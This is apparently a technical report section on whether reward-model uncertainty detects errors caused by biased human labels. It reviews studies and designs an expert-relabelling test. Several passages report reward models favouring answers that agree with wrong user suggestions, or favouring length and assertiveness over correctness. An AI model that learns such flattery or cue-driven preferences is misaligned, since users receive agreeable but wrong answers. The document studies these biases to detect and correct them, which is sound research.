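Raters who differ in how much they like a cue will split their votes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models are less certain when this happens, using the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving aside ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

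The researchers read samples of these contested pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was the most common reason, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Factual or other errors contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. So people can favour long answers overall and still often disagree about length, and some of the votes in these datasets do show signs of that preference.

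Ordinary reward models did not detect disagreement among annotators. A model that did would give contested pairs smaller margins than agreed pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing would give 0.5. Every model that outputs a single score, including two large public ones, had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, so a developer who treated small margins as a sign of disagreement would have done slightly worse than by guessing.

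Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's choice lowered the reward model's confidence but did not make it better at identifying contested pairs. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the average probability the model gave to the response it preferred fell from 79% to 67%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. But the AUROC for detecting contested pairs also fell, from 0.46 to 0.44. Lower average confidence is therefore not enough to show that a model's uncertainty estimates have improved.

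Zhang and colleagues did better with reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One model, trained on all the votes, predicts a mean and a spread. It reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it chose the preferred response as accurately as the ordinary models. Another model predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, and it reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The improvements are modest, but they show that a reward model can learn something about where people disagree.

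This test used annotator disagreement as its standard. If all the annotators preferred the same assertive but wrong answer, the pair would count as agreed, and a confident prediction would be the desired result. The test covers margins and predicted spread, which are closer to aleatoric uncertainty, and does not show how the members of an ensemble would behave on contested pairs.

### Confident errors on a benchmark

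The test in *RewardUQ* comes closest to counting confident errors. It sorts predictions by whether they are confident and whether they match a benchmark's labels. It compares four kinds of uncertainty estimate: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Laplace approximation on a single linear head. The language models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, so the test is much closer to current practice than those from 2022 and 2023.

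The Laplace approximation did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a model that had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, made predictions more accurate and more often both confident and correct. This advantage was largest for the methods that keep the language model's representation frozen.

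*RewardUQ* reports the confident-true and confident-false rates only in charts, so the trends are clearer than the exact values. As models grew, the confident-true rate rose faster than the confident-false rate fell. The ranking score also improved less and less with size, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models. A developer who moves to a larger reward model should therefore expect an increase in confident correct predictions and a smaller reduction in confident errors.

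That ranking score can also hide a high rate of confident errors. With the weights that *RewardUQ* uses, it equals

confident-true rate / (a + 0.2 × (1 − a)) − confident-false rate / ((1 − a) + 0.2 × a),

where a is the share of predictions that match the labels. Consider two reward models that are both right 80% of the time. One makes confident and true predictions on 40% of pairs and confident errors on 2%. The other has rates of 60% and 10.5%. Both score about 0.42, although the second makes five times as many confident errors. Someone who must decide whether to trust a reward model's confidence should look at the confident-false rate separately.

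Even that rate depends on how wide the developers make the score intervals. *RewardUQ* extends each interval two standard deviations on either side of the score for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Laplace approximation. Wider intervals overlap more often, so widening them would turn some confident errors into unconfident ones without changing what the model had learned.

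The benchmark is RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardUQ* does not say who made the benchmark's labels. The methods were tuned on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI feedback, so human raters' biases could have reached those models only indirectly. If the benchmark's labels are more accurate than the training labels, some of the models' confident errors should come from biased training labels. But others would come from unfamiliar prompts, weak reasoning and mistakes in the benchmark itself, and *RewardUQ* does not separate the errors by length or tone.

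### Problems with exact answers

Afrin and Shihab audited five automated judges using 320 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems whose answers are right or wrong whatever raters think of the working. A small language model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and the judges scored them. The researchers tried every possible panel of judges, from one member to all five, on the same solutions, so that a large panel couldn't look better just because it happened to contain the best judge. They set aside 120 of the problems for the final comparison.

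The panel of five picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of the chosen solutions less. But penalising disagreement between the judges did not detectably improve on simply averaging their scores. The difference was 0.8 points (interval −1.7 to 4.2), or one problem out of 120.

The test had little power to find a difference, because the language model that wrote the solutions was weak. Only 3% of its solutions were correct, and 41% of the problems had a correct one among the 32. On the rest, every rule had to pick a wrong solution. A test with a better language model might show that the penalty helps or hurts.

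Three studies have compared cautious rules with a plain average. Coste and colleagues found a clear advantage for the cautious rules in an experiment with 25% wrong labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, with the average usually at or near the top, and Afrin and Shihab detected no difference. Outside the experiment with 25% wrong labels, much of an ensemble's benefit seems to come from averaging, which ignores disagreement between the members. Evidence that ensembles help therefore does not by itself show that their uncertainty estimates work.

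Exact answers can expose an error that all the judges share, which the raters' votes can't, but they don't show what caused it. A judge may prefer a wrong solution because biased labels trained it to favor confident working, or because it can't solve the problem. The GSM8K audit didn't manipulate or relabel any human comparisons, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Afrin and Shihab also show how uncertain the standard for quality becomes when prompts have no exact answers. They compared two judges from different model families, both kept out of the panels, as possible measures of quality. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. An ensemble could therefore look accurate by one judge and inaccurate by the other. The experiments that treat one larger reward model as the truth face the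 same risk, although their judges may be better than these.

In a separate audit, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four judges carried about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. They used a learned judge to measure quality, so some of the apparent shared error may belong to that judge. They also calculated a guaranteed limit on the panel's error from 80 GSM8K problems, but it was too loose to be informative. A useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs of solutions.

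### Using an ensemble to find wrong labels

Developers can also use an ensemble to check its own training data, treating a label as suspect when the members score the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used an ensemble to find suspect labels and checked them with GPT-4.

The method suits random label noise, because labels reversed by careless clicks contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, and the members' predictions will tend to follow that pattern. When labellers share a bias, the pattern itself is wrong. On pairs like the lavender pair, the 27% of labels that favour the careful answer look suspect, and a developer who reversed them would raise the firm answer's share to 100%.

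A language model can catch this mistake only if it doesn't share the raters' preferences. The three models that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. Agreement between GPT-4 and an ensemble would therefore be weak evidence that a suspect label was wrong, particularly on a conflict pair.

### The missing comparison with experts

None of these tests used expert relabels as ground truth, and no published experiment appears to have checked whether a reward model's uncertainty rises on pairs where experts overturned a biased human label. The argument that uncertainty stays low on such pairs is based on the mathematics of shared errors and on indirect evidence. The most relevant evidence is the drift towards longer outputs and more copying in *Helping or Herding?*. The human labels also favoured these traits, but nobody established that this preference was a mistake.

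Some of the necessary labels already exist in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. Zhang and colleagues trained on all four votes, so their reward models also learned from the experts' objections. A researcher could instead train an ensemble on only the crowdworkers' votes and test it on held-out pairs. By Jha's figures, there are about 265 pairs on which both experts preferred one response and both crowdworkers preferred the other, and about 2,200 on which all four gave the same label. By a rough calculation, that is enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.55 from chance. The test would show whether the ensemble is more uncertain where experts disagree with crowdworkers, but not how often the experts are correcting a systematic bias.

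## How to relabel with experts so that bias and novelty come apart

The pairs in MultiPref were not chosen to test for a particular bias. Such a test needs pairs in which the cue suspected of causing the bias favours the worse answer, and many of them must be about subjects covered in the reward model's training data. Otherwise, high uncertainty about an unusual subject could be mistaken for a sign of bias, as in the breadfruit example.

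This design sorts pairs by familiarity and by conflict, then compares the reward model's judgments with those of experts in each group. The closest precedent comes from survey research. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 opinion-survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real survey data. All six models shared 58% of the error variance, so that part showed up in the comparison with human answers but not in the models' disagreement with each other. Zerhoudi then estimated the bias on each question from seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. This reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129 and left the disagreement unchanged.

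### Choosing the cue and the pairs

Before seeing the experts' verdicts, the developer writes down the suspected cue and how to measure it. A word count is enough for length. For assertiveness, people who take no other part in the test can rate each answer's tone, as one group of crowdworkers did for Hosking and colleagues. A developer who instead checks 20 unrelated features after seeing the verdicts has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect by luck.

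Familiar pairs should come from a random sample of the original comparisons that the developer kept out of training. They cover the same subjects as the training data, and conflict pairs are about as common among them. The cleanest way to get novel pairs is to leave a few subjects out of the reward model's training data. A developer who can't retrain the model can use an unrelated language model to measure how far each prompt lies from the training prompts, and choose the most distant. Measuring distance in the reward model's own representation would be circular when testing a method like the Laplace approximation, which already calculates how well the training data covered a pair's features.

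Conflict between the cue and quality is harder to arrange, because the developer knows in advance which answer has more of the cue but not which answer is worse. The practical solution is to sample pairs with a clear difference in the cue and assign them to groups after the experts have judged them.

| Group | Experts prefer | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no conflict | The answer with more of the cue | Shows whether the uncertainty estimate detects ordinary errors |
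| Familiar, conflict | The answer with less of the cue | Contains errors that biased labels could explain and novelty could not |
| Novel, no conflict | The answer with more of the cue | Shows the effect of novelty alone |
| Novel, conflict | The answer with less of the cue | Shows whether conflict adds anything to the effect of novelty |

If experts side with the less assertive answer in a quarter of cases, 800 familiar pairs will produce about 200 conflict pairs. Researchers can also plant errors, as Wu and Aji did, which lets them create as many conflict pairs as they need and know in advance which answer is worse. But planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, and the edited text may be unfamiliar to the reward model, so planted errors work better as a supplement to natural conflict pairs.

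### Freezing the model and briefing the experts

Before the experts start relabeling, the developer saves the reward model's preference and uncertainty for every pair, and the uncertainty threshold above which a pair is flagged. The threshold should come from other data, because widening the score intervals can turn confident errors into unconfident ones. Reward margins, predicted spreads and ensemble disagreement measure different things, so each needs a separate threshold and separate results.

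At least two experts then judge each pair, with the answers in random order. They should not see the raters' choice or the model's scores, because either could sway a close decision. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which relabelled a multilingual dataset about speakers' attributes, hid model outputs from its main annotators during the initial labelling.

The experts should also record their verdicts before they discuss them. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three PhD annotators ranked research reports written by AI systems. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion. Discussion may well have corrected some mistakes, but verdicts that people reach together are no longer independent evidence. A developer can keep both sets of verdicts and use the first set to estimate how reliable the experts are.

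It helps to ask experts whether each answer is correct before asking which is better. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, did this for answers to questions about images. In pilot rounds, some experts objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions, the experts' verdicts on correctness were unanimous 75% of the time, up from 61%. In a test for bias, asking the two questions separately also shows which experts recognise an error in the longer answer but prefer it anyway.

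Experts need time and tools to check facts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on curating a large preference dataset, people who used a language model and a retrieval tool scored 93% and 84% on the two reported measures, compared with 81% and 76% for people without language-model tools. But for this test, a search engine and reference books are safer than a language model's judgment, because the same paper reports strong biases in language models' annotations.

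Where possible, the experts should judge versions of the answers with the cue removed. An editor can rewrite both lavender answers in the same plain tone, while the reward model's frozen scores still refer to the originals. The editor must be careful not to change the claims. For example, the firm answer includes the claim that a hard cut *always* brings the plant back stronger, and changing "always" to "often" would make the advice less wrong.

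Length is harder to remove because shortening an answer usually removes content. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better documents were usually longer, so rather than remove the length difference, the researchers regenerated the worse document in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 further comparisons. Assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length.

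Yang and colleagues caution that this may not be a bias, since thorough legal work may need to be longer. Even so, these lawyers' judgments alone could not show that a crowd overvalues length. A developer can measure how strongly the experts respond to the cue by running the same kind of reversal on a sample of pairs.

### Why a pooled score misleads

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 pairs and gets the following results. The numbers are invented, and the two novel groups are merged for simplicity. An error is a preference that the experts reject.

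| Group | Pairs | Errors | Errors flagged | Correct preferences flagged | Error rate, flagged pairs | Error rate, unflagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no conflict | 400 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% | 10% |
| Familiar, conflict | 200 | 120 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 60% |
| Novel | 400 | 160 | 96 | 144 | 40% | 40% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 320 | 112 | 188 | 37% | 30% |

In the bottom row, flagged and unflagged pairs have the same error rate within each group, so the uncertainty estimate looks informative only when familiar and novel pairs are pooled. The model is then wrong on 37% of flagged pairs and 30% of unflagged ones, a difference that would be statistically significant on a standard test. The difference arises because novel pairs are more likely to be flagged (60%, compared with 10% of familiar pairs) and the model is more likely to be wrong on them (40%, compared with 27%).

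Of the 120 errors on familiar conflict pairs, 108 go unflagged. Some of the 120 may have nothing to do with the cue, since the model also misjudges 10% of familiar pairs that have no conflict. If that rate applied here, about 20 would be ordinary errors and about 100 would come from the bias. A developer who relied on the pooled figures would trust the model most on the unflagged pairs, which include nearly all of these errors.

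Pooling different kinds of estimate can also hide a useful signal. In a secondary analysis, Zerhoudi tested whether disagreement among the language models predicted errors in four kinds of survey estimate. The AUROC was 0.59 for all four kinds together, where 0.5 is chance, but it was 0.72 for differences between countries and 0.47 for full distributions of answers.

The example also shows the danger of relabelling only the pairs flagged as uncertain, though doing so may save money on experts. The experts would find 112 errors in the 300 flagged pairs, but only 12 of those errors (11%) would be on familiar conflict pairs, which account for 38% of the errors in the full sample. The developer would conclude that bias was a minor problem, and would have no expert labels on unflagged pairs to reveal the mistake.

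Oversampling items on which a language model disagrees with the existing labels also distorts the sample. *WhoSaidIt* did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and acknowledges a possible circularity, because it later tested the same model on those items. In a test for bias, this method would tend to miss pairs on which the language model and the raters both preferred the firm wrong answer.

The safest approach is to draw pairs at random from the familiar and novel sets separately. Developers can still oversample flagged pairs if they know each pair's chance of selection. If the sample includes 60% of flagged pairs and 20% of unflagged ones, each unflagged pair should count three times as much as a flagged one in the totals. Afrin and Shihab also recommend plotting disagreement against error to show cases with low disagreement and high error, and checking whether prompt or response length explains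 the pattern.

### Reading the result

The main measure, the gap, is the share of the model's errors that it flags minus the share of its correct preferences that it flags. The gap is zero in every group of the example.

Zerhoudi offers a useful rule for drawing a conclusion from such a measure. The researcher fixes a margin before looking at the human data, then checks whether the 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of it. If the interval includes the margin, the result is unresolved. The margin should not depend on the interval's width, because imprecise data would then pass more easily. Under this rule, 48% of Zerhoudi's comparisons between countries were unresolved, which a count of right and wrong estimates would have hidden.

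Suppose a developer decides that a gap of less than 10 percentage points is too small to rely on. In the table, "above" and "below" mean that the whole interval is above or below 10 points.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Gap above 10 points on familiar conflict pairs | Uncertainty detects bias errors |
| Gap below 10 points on familiar conflict pairs but above it on familiar pairs without a conflict | Uncertainty detects ordinary errors but misses bias errors |
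| Gap below 10 points in both familiar groups, with far more flags on novel pairs | Uncertainty detects only novelty |
| Interval on familiar conflict pairs includes 10 points | Inconclusive |

The invented data fit the third row. The familiar pairs without a conflict are needed as a control. If an estimate also misses ordinary errors, it may be poor in general, and its failure on conflict pairs is then weak evidence about bias in particular.

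Before accepting the first row's conclusion, the developer should use the raters' labels for the familiar pairs to check which of the model's errors the raters also made. If the gap disappears among these shared errors, the uncertainty estimate has detected where the model departs from the raters' votes, but not the bias in those votes.

Uncertainty might also be higher on conflict pairs in general, whether the reward model gets them right or wrong. If the estimate flagged 40% of both errors and correct preferences on familiar conflict pairs, but only 10% of familiar pairs without a conflict, the gap between errors and correct preferences would be zero, but the flags would still help a developer decide what to send to experts. This could happen if the training data contained few conflict pairs. Comparing novel pairs with and without a conflict shows whether conflict raises uncertainty there.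 If the estimate flags 60% of both groups, novelty is enough to explain the flags.

### How many pairs the test needs

With 200 familiar conflict pairs, as in the example, the observed gap of zero has a 95% interval from about −8.5 to +8.5 points, which narrowly excludes a gap of 10 points. Even if the true gap were zero, sampling variation would leave the result inconclusive about 36% of the time.

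Comparing the error rates of flagged and unflagged pairs is even less precise. Only 20 of the 200 pairs were flagged, so the difference has an interval of about 23 percentage points either way. AUROC uses the full range of uncertainty values instead of a threshold, but with 120 errors and 80 correct preferences, its interval around 0.5 would still run from 0.42 to 0.58.

About 400 familiar conflict pairs would give a 90% chance of showing that the gap is below 10 points when it is really zero. The larger sample would also help if the estimate worked and flagged, for example, 30% of errors and 10% of correct preferences. The interval for that 20-point gap would start at about 12.6 points with 400 pairs, but at 9.5 with 200, which would be inconclusive. These figures assume the error and flag rates in the example, so a developer should recalculate them after a pilot.

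They also assume that the pairs are independent, which is often untrue when several come from the same prompt. Zerhoudi had 14,388 comparisons between countries but only 60 questions, and therefore resampled whole questions to calculate the intervals. If a developer takes four pairs from each prompt and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 400 pairs give about as much information as 210 independent ones. Using one pair per prompt avoids this loss.

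### When experts differ, or are wrong

Some pairs have no right answer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement beyond chance was higher on law and regulation (0.50) than on the arts (0.35), as one would expect if some disagreement is about taste.

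Pairs of equally good responses can make uncertainty estimates look better at detecting errors than they are. A good reward model should be uncertain about such a pair, and experts will reject whichever response it scores higher about half the time. The pairs flagged as uncertain will then often be counted as errors, even though they are only close calls. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of models that detect sexism in Arabic comments, found that the models' errors were concentrated on comments that had divided the three annotators, where the majority label recorded only which side had two votes.

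Yasunaga and colleagues dropped pairs on which three experts gave three different verdicts or the majority called a tie, which is reasonable for a benchmark that needs clear answers. In a test of uncertainty, it's better to put these contested pairs in a separate group and compare the model's predicted probability with the experts' split. The usual measure of calibration error is ill-defined for them because they have no single correct label, as earlier work cited in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows. The developer also can't rely on the model's uncertainty to find these pairs. In image recognition, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and disagreement among people.

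Expert mistakes do more damage, because the expert's verdict determines both a pair's group and whether the model is counted as right. Suppose a single expert judges 800 familiar pairs and is wrong 10% of the time, at random. The more assertive answer is actually better in 600 of the pairs and worse in 200. The expert moves 60 pairs into the conflict group by mistake and leaves 180 real conflict pairs there. If the reward model has the error rates in the example, it correctly prefers the assertive answer in 54 of the 60 misplaced pairs, and the test counts all 54 as errors. It also makes 108 real errors on the other 180 pairs. A third of the apparent bias errors are therefore the expert's mistakes. Most of those 54 would be unflagged, so they would look like the confident errors the test is meant to find.

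Requiring two experts to agree largely solves this problem if their mistakes are independent. Both would be wrong about only 1% of pairs, so about 5 of the 103 apparent errors in the conflict group would be false. However, the experts would disagree on 18% of pairs, leaving those unresolved. Real experts may do worse. If every pair had a right answer, 71% agreement would mean that each expert was wrong about 17% of the time, and about 12% of the pairs in the conflict group would still be there by mistake.

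A cue preference shared by the experts distorts the result in the other direction. If the same firm tone sways both experts on 60 of the 200 real conflict pairs, they will agree on the wrong answer and move those pairs out of the conflict group, so the test will count the model's errors on them as correct preferences. Planted errors and edited answers are the best defence, because the developer can check how often the experts miss errors whose positions are known.

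### Using two references

Afrin and Shihab's remedy for noisy references applies when experts give ratings on the same scale as the reward model's scores. Let e be the error in an ensemble's average score, with one expert's rating equal to the true quality plus an error η₁ and another's equal to the true quality plus η₂. All errors average zero. Subtracting each rating from the ensemble's score gives two apparent errors, e − η₁ and e − η₂. If the three errors are uncorrelated,

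variance of (e − η₁) = Var(e) + Var(η₁),

covariance of (e − η₁) and (e − η₂) = Var(e).

The covariance therefore removes the expert noise, which looks like an error shared by the ensemble members when there is only one reference. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true error variance of 0.625, increasing the noise in the references raised the estimate from one reference from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two stayed at 0.62.

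The simulation drew the references' errors independently, but real experts' errors may be correlated. In the earlier example with five ensemble members, the error variance was 1.05, of which 1.00 came from a bias towards assertive answers. If both experts share that bias at half the strength, each subtraction removes half of the ensemble's bias, and the covariance is 0.30. The remedy then removes the random noise but also hides most of the bias.

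Afrin and Shihab therefore consider the method most credible when the two references work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. Two reward models from different families are a weaker choice. In their test of two such models on maths problems with at least one correct candidate solution, one model ranked a correct solution first 73% of the time and the other 66%.

For the lavender pair, one reference could be a horticulturist who compares the answers. The other could be someone who looks up how old lavender responds to pruning, writes down the correct advice before seeing either answer, and then marks which answer contradicts it. Because the advice is written first, the tone of the answers can't influence it. If the references give picks instead of ratings, the developer can count a preference as an error only when both references reject it. This similarly reduces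 the effect of random mistakes and depends on the same independence between the references.

### What the relabelling would cost

Hourly rates for experts vary widely across recent projects. Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour to specialists in mathematics and 30 academic subjects. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour, and the time of volunteer lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding documents and images on specialist subjects, paid a base rate of $7 an hour, which it describes as competitive with teaching assistants' wages at the annotators' universities.

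The time per item varies just as much. The 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, and their choices matched the majority of the other lawyers 66% of the time. Yang and colleagues suspect that some of this speed came from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. Annotators for *MRMR* needed about 10 minutes to label a question and 4 minutes to validate one. For *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes finding and explaining contradictions in each pair of scientific peer reviews, and could work at most six hours a day to reduce fatigue.

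To get 400 familiar conflict pairs on which two experts agree, a developer would need to sample about 1,900 familiar pairs, assuming the same 10% error rate and one real conflict pair in four. The two experts would make 3,800 judgments, which would cost about $16,000 at two minutes each and $125 an hour. Ten minutes each is more realistic if the experts check facts, and at $250 an hour the cost would then be about $158,000. The novel pairs would add to this, but a few hundred are enough to show a rise in flags from 10% to 60%.

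The developer can reduce the number of judgments by about a quarter, to about 2,900, by having one expert judge all the familiar pairs and a second expert judge only some of them. The second expert would get every apparent conflict pair, meaning those on which the first preferred the less assertive answer, mixed with a random third of the rest to make the first verdict harder to guess. Most conflict pairs that the first expert missed would stay in the wrong group, but the developer can use the random third to estimate how many the first expert missed.

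## Finding and correcting the bias without relying on uncertainty

Before paying experts, a developer can cheaply check whether a reward model responds to the suspected cue by comparing its scores for two versions of an answer that make the same claims but differ in the cue. In the lavender example, the learned score was r = q + b × c. Quality, q, is the same for both versions, so the reward margin between them is b times the difference in the cue. If an editor made the careful answer 1.5 units firmer without changing its advice, its score would rise by 1.5. The test would detect this rise even if every member of an ensemble agreed on it, because it measures the rise itself rather than disagreement among the members.

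### Rewriting answers to change one cue

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this kind of test on five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each cue, rewrote each answer to add the cue, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, because a language model also changes other aspects of the phrasing when it rewrites a text, and both rewrites should contain similar changes of that kind.

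The rewriting is still imperfect. In the paper's example for length, the longer answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and softens "improves" to "may experience", so it has more information and more hedging as well as more words.

The researchers scored the pairs with four public reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data. They then calculated each model's skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the cue. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people.

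Across the five cues, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Comparing these overall rates can hide disagreement on individual questions. The models chose the more agreeable version somewhat less often than people did, but they still contradicted the human majority on that cue about 40% of the time, because models and people preferred agreement on different questions.

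Part of that miscalibration is noise in the human votes. The paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%. The crowdworkers averaged 74.1% on agreement with the user and 71.9% on length. They could also vote for a tie, which lowers the average expected by chance, but the majority vote on any single pair is still clearly a weak reference. The differences in skew are more reliable because they compare averages over about 90 pairs.

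Even without noise, a majority vote can reveal only where the model exaggerates people's preferences, not where the majority is wrong. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, so this cue had the lowest miscalibration of the five. If people give lists too much credit, the models have learned the same mistake, and comparing them with the majority vote won't detect it.

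The questions about vagueness concerned research on language processing, so the study's researchers judged those pairs themselves. Their judgments are closer to an expert reference, although they knew which effect they were looking for. Miscalibration on these pairs exceeded 50%. A language model would be a poor substitute for human judges here. When three proprietary models were used as judges, they picked the more agreeable version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

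### Testing with known answers

Questions with a known answer avoid the problem of a mistaken majority. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test four strong recent reward models and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

Researchers tested for a bias against hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A reward model that can do the task should score the plain correct answer highest, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer. All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In these conflict pairs, the bias favors an answer that is objectively worse.

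The length test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wrong solutions averaged 184 words, correct ones 171, and padded versions of the correct ones 477. The older model preferred the padded solutions. Several of the newer models penalised them, which made those models more likely to score a wrong solution above a correct one when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of a reward model's bias from what raters usually like.

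To measure bias toward agreeing with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer to these questions, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

Like other tests with exact answers, these can't show whether biased raters caused the errors or how a model behaves on subjects without checkable answers. However, a model that penalises hedging on general-knowledge questions probably penalises it on pruning questions too.

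### Taking the cue out of the model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the bias with extra training. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the cue, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. With 500 to 1,000 additional pairs per cue, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.7 points) and jargon (down 17.0). Miscalibration rose by about four points on lists and agreement with the user, which is within the margin of error. Because these pairs add the cue only to rejected answers, the model may learn to penalize the cue instead of ignoring it.

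Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal representation of an answer without retraining the model. For each cue, they averaged the representations of answers with the cue, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then replaced the representation h of any new answer with

h − α (p · h) p,

where α controls how much of the component along p to remove. With α = 1, none of it remains when the model calculates the score.

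The correction reduced the length and hedging biases, and in three of the five models it also reduced a preference for answers at certain positions in a list of options. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The formal test ruled out a loss of five points or more, which is a lenient standard.

The correction didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with the user. Reward models seem to represent agreement in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so removing the direction that represents agreement also made them less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right. There was also no clear remedy for a subtler bias, in which scores depended on how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing.

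The right correction strength, α, also varies between reward models. In a separate test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct and incorrect answers and measured the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and its accuracy. Setting α = 1 raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A developer therefore needs answers of known quality to choose α, even though finding p requires little data.

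### Learning from a few expert labels

When no program can check the answers, the developer needs expert verdicts, but verdicts on a sample of answer pairs can improve judgments about many others. For example, the developer can train a second model to predict when experts would reject the reward model's preference. Lahlou and colleagues' direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP) also trains a separate model to predict errors. Its uncertainty estimate can be high even where every member of an ensemble agrees, because it learns from the original model's errors rather than from disagreement among models.

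The second model has to learn from expert verdicts on pairs that the reward model did not train on. If it learned from the original raters' votes on those pairs instead, it would learn only where the reward model's predictions differ from their votes.

Knowing which cue biases the reward model isn't enough to predict its errors. In the invented relabelling results, the model preferred the more assertive answer on 480 familiar pairs and was wrong on 120 of them, or 25%. It preferred the less assertive answer on the other 120 and was wrong on 40, or 33%. Flagging every preference for an assertive answer would be a worse way to find errors than flagging pairs at random, because the assertive answer was usually better in that sample.

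The reward margin supplies the missing information. If unbiased experts vote according to quality and the learned score is q + b × c, then

P(expert picks B) = sigmoid(margin − b × [c(B) − c(A)]),

where the margin is r(B) − r(A). A developer can estimate b with a logistic regression of the experts' verdicts on the margin and the difference in the cue. For the lavender pair, the corrected margin is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which favours the careful answer. With 400 verdicts and a cue difference whose standard deviation is 1, the standard error of b would be between 0.1 and 0.2. That is enough to find a bias of 1 but not a bias of 0.1. The regression leaves in place any bias that the experts share with the raters.

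A developer can also use the expert labels when training the reward model. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a few trusted labels with many biased ones. The trusted labels came from people and the biased ones from a language model, but the same algebra applies when experts supply the trusted labels and raters supply the biased ones.

Each label pulls the reward model's parameters in some direction, called a gradient. Let g_E be the average gradient from experts' labels on n pairs, g_R the average from raters' labels on the same n pairs, and G_R the average from raters' labels on N other pairs. The method updates the model with

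ĝ = (1 − a − k) g_R + a g_E + k G_R,

where a and k are weights that it adjusts during training. If both are 1, this becomes G_R + (g_E − g_R), which is the raters' gradient plus a correction for how far they differ from the experts on the pairs that both judged.

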